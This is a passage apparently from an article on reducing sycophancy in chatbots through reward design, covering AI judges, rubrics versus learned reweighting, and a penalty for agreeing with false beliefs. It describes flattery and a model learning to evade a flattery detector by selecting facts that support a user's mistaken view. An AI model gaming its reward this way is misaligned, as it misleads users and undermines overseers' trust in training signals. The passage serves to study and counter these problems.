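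Separate scores help only if the score for substance is accurate. Annotators who miss errors in confidently worded answers will rate them highly for accuracy, so tone will still affect the total. AI judges also have trouble assessing accuracy. When Cao and colleagues' judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. The substance score would be much more useful if people with good evidence, or a program where possible, checked the facts.

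A written rubric lists the qualities a judge should consider but usually doesn't specify how much each one matters. Cao and colleagues compared rubrics with a method they call reweighting, which learns from labelled examples how to combine a judge's verdicts on separate attributes. Using all 87 attributes, reweighting raised the 21 judges' average agreement with the labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. When both methods used the same six attributes, reweighting was more accurate than a rubric for three of the four judges tested and almost equal for the fourth.

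But many of those labels record people's preferences, so if the people who supplied them rewarded flattery, reweighting would reward it too. A developer can instead use a rubric to instruct a judge to ignore praise, whatever past raters liked. The developer could also combine the two methods, using a rubric to define each quality and then setting the weights.

### Penalising the display

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making such agreement more common. In the business-plan example, the same calculation gives a penalty of 0.43 on flattering answers at β = 0.25, which would bring flattery from 85% back to the original 50%. No penalty is needed at β = 1, because training already reduces flattery.

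The proposal depends on a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and that a model could learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes. A chatbot penalised for "You're absolutely right" might learn to drop the phrase but still support a user's mistaken belief by selecting facts that fit it.

A penalty is safer when it depends on whether the attitude is justified. Reward calibration does this for stated confidence, rewarding it on good answers and penalising it on bad ones. For flattery, a developer could give the chatbot business plans of known quality and reward it for praising the sound ones and pointing out flaws in the rest, such as a mistake in the sales forecast. The chatbot would then not be rewarded for simply dropping the compliments.
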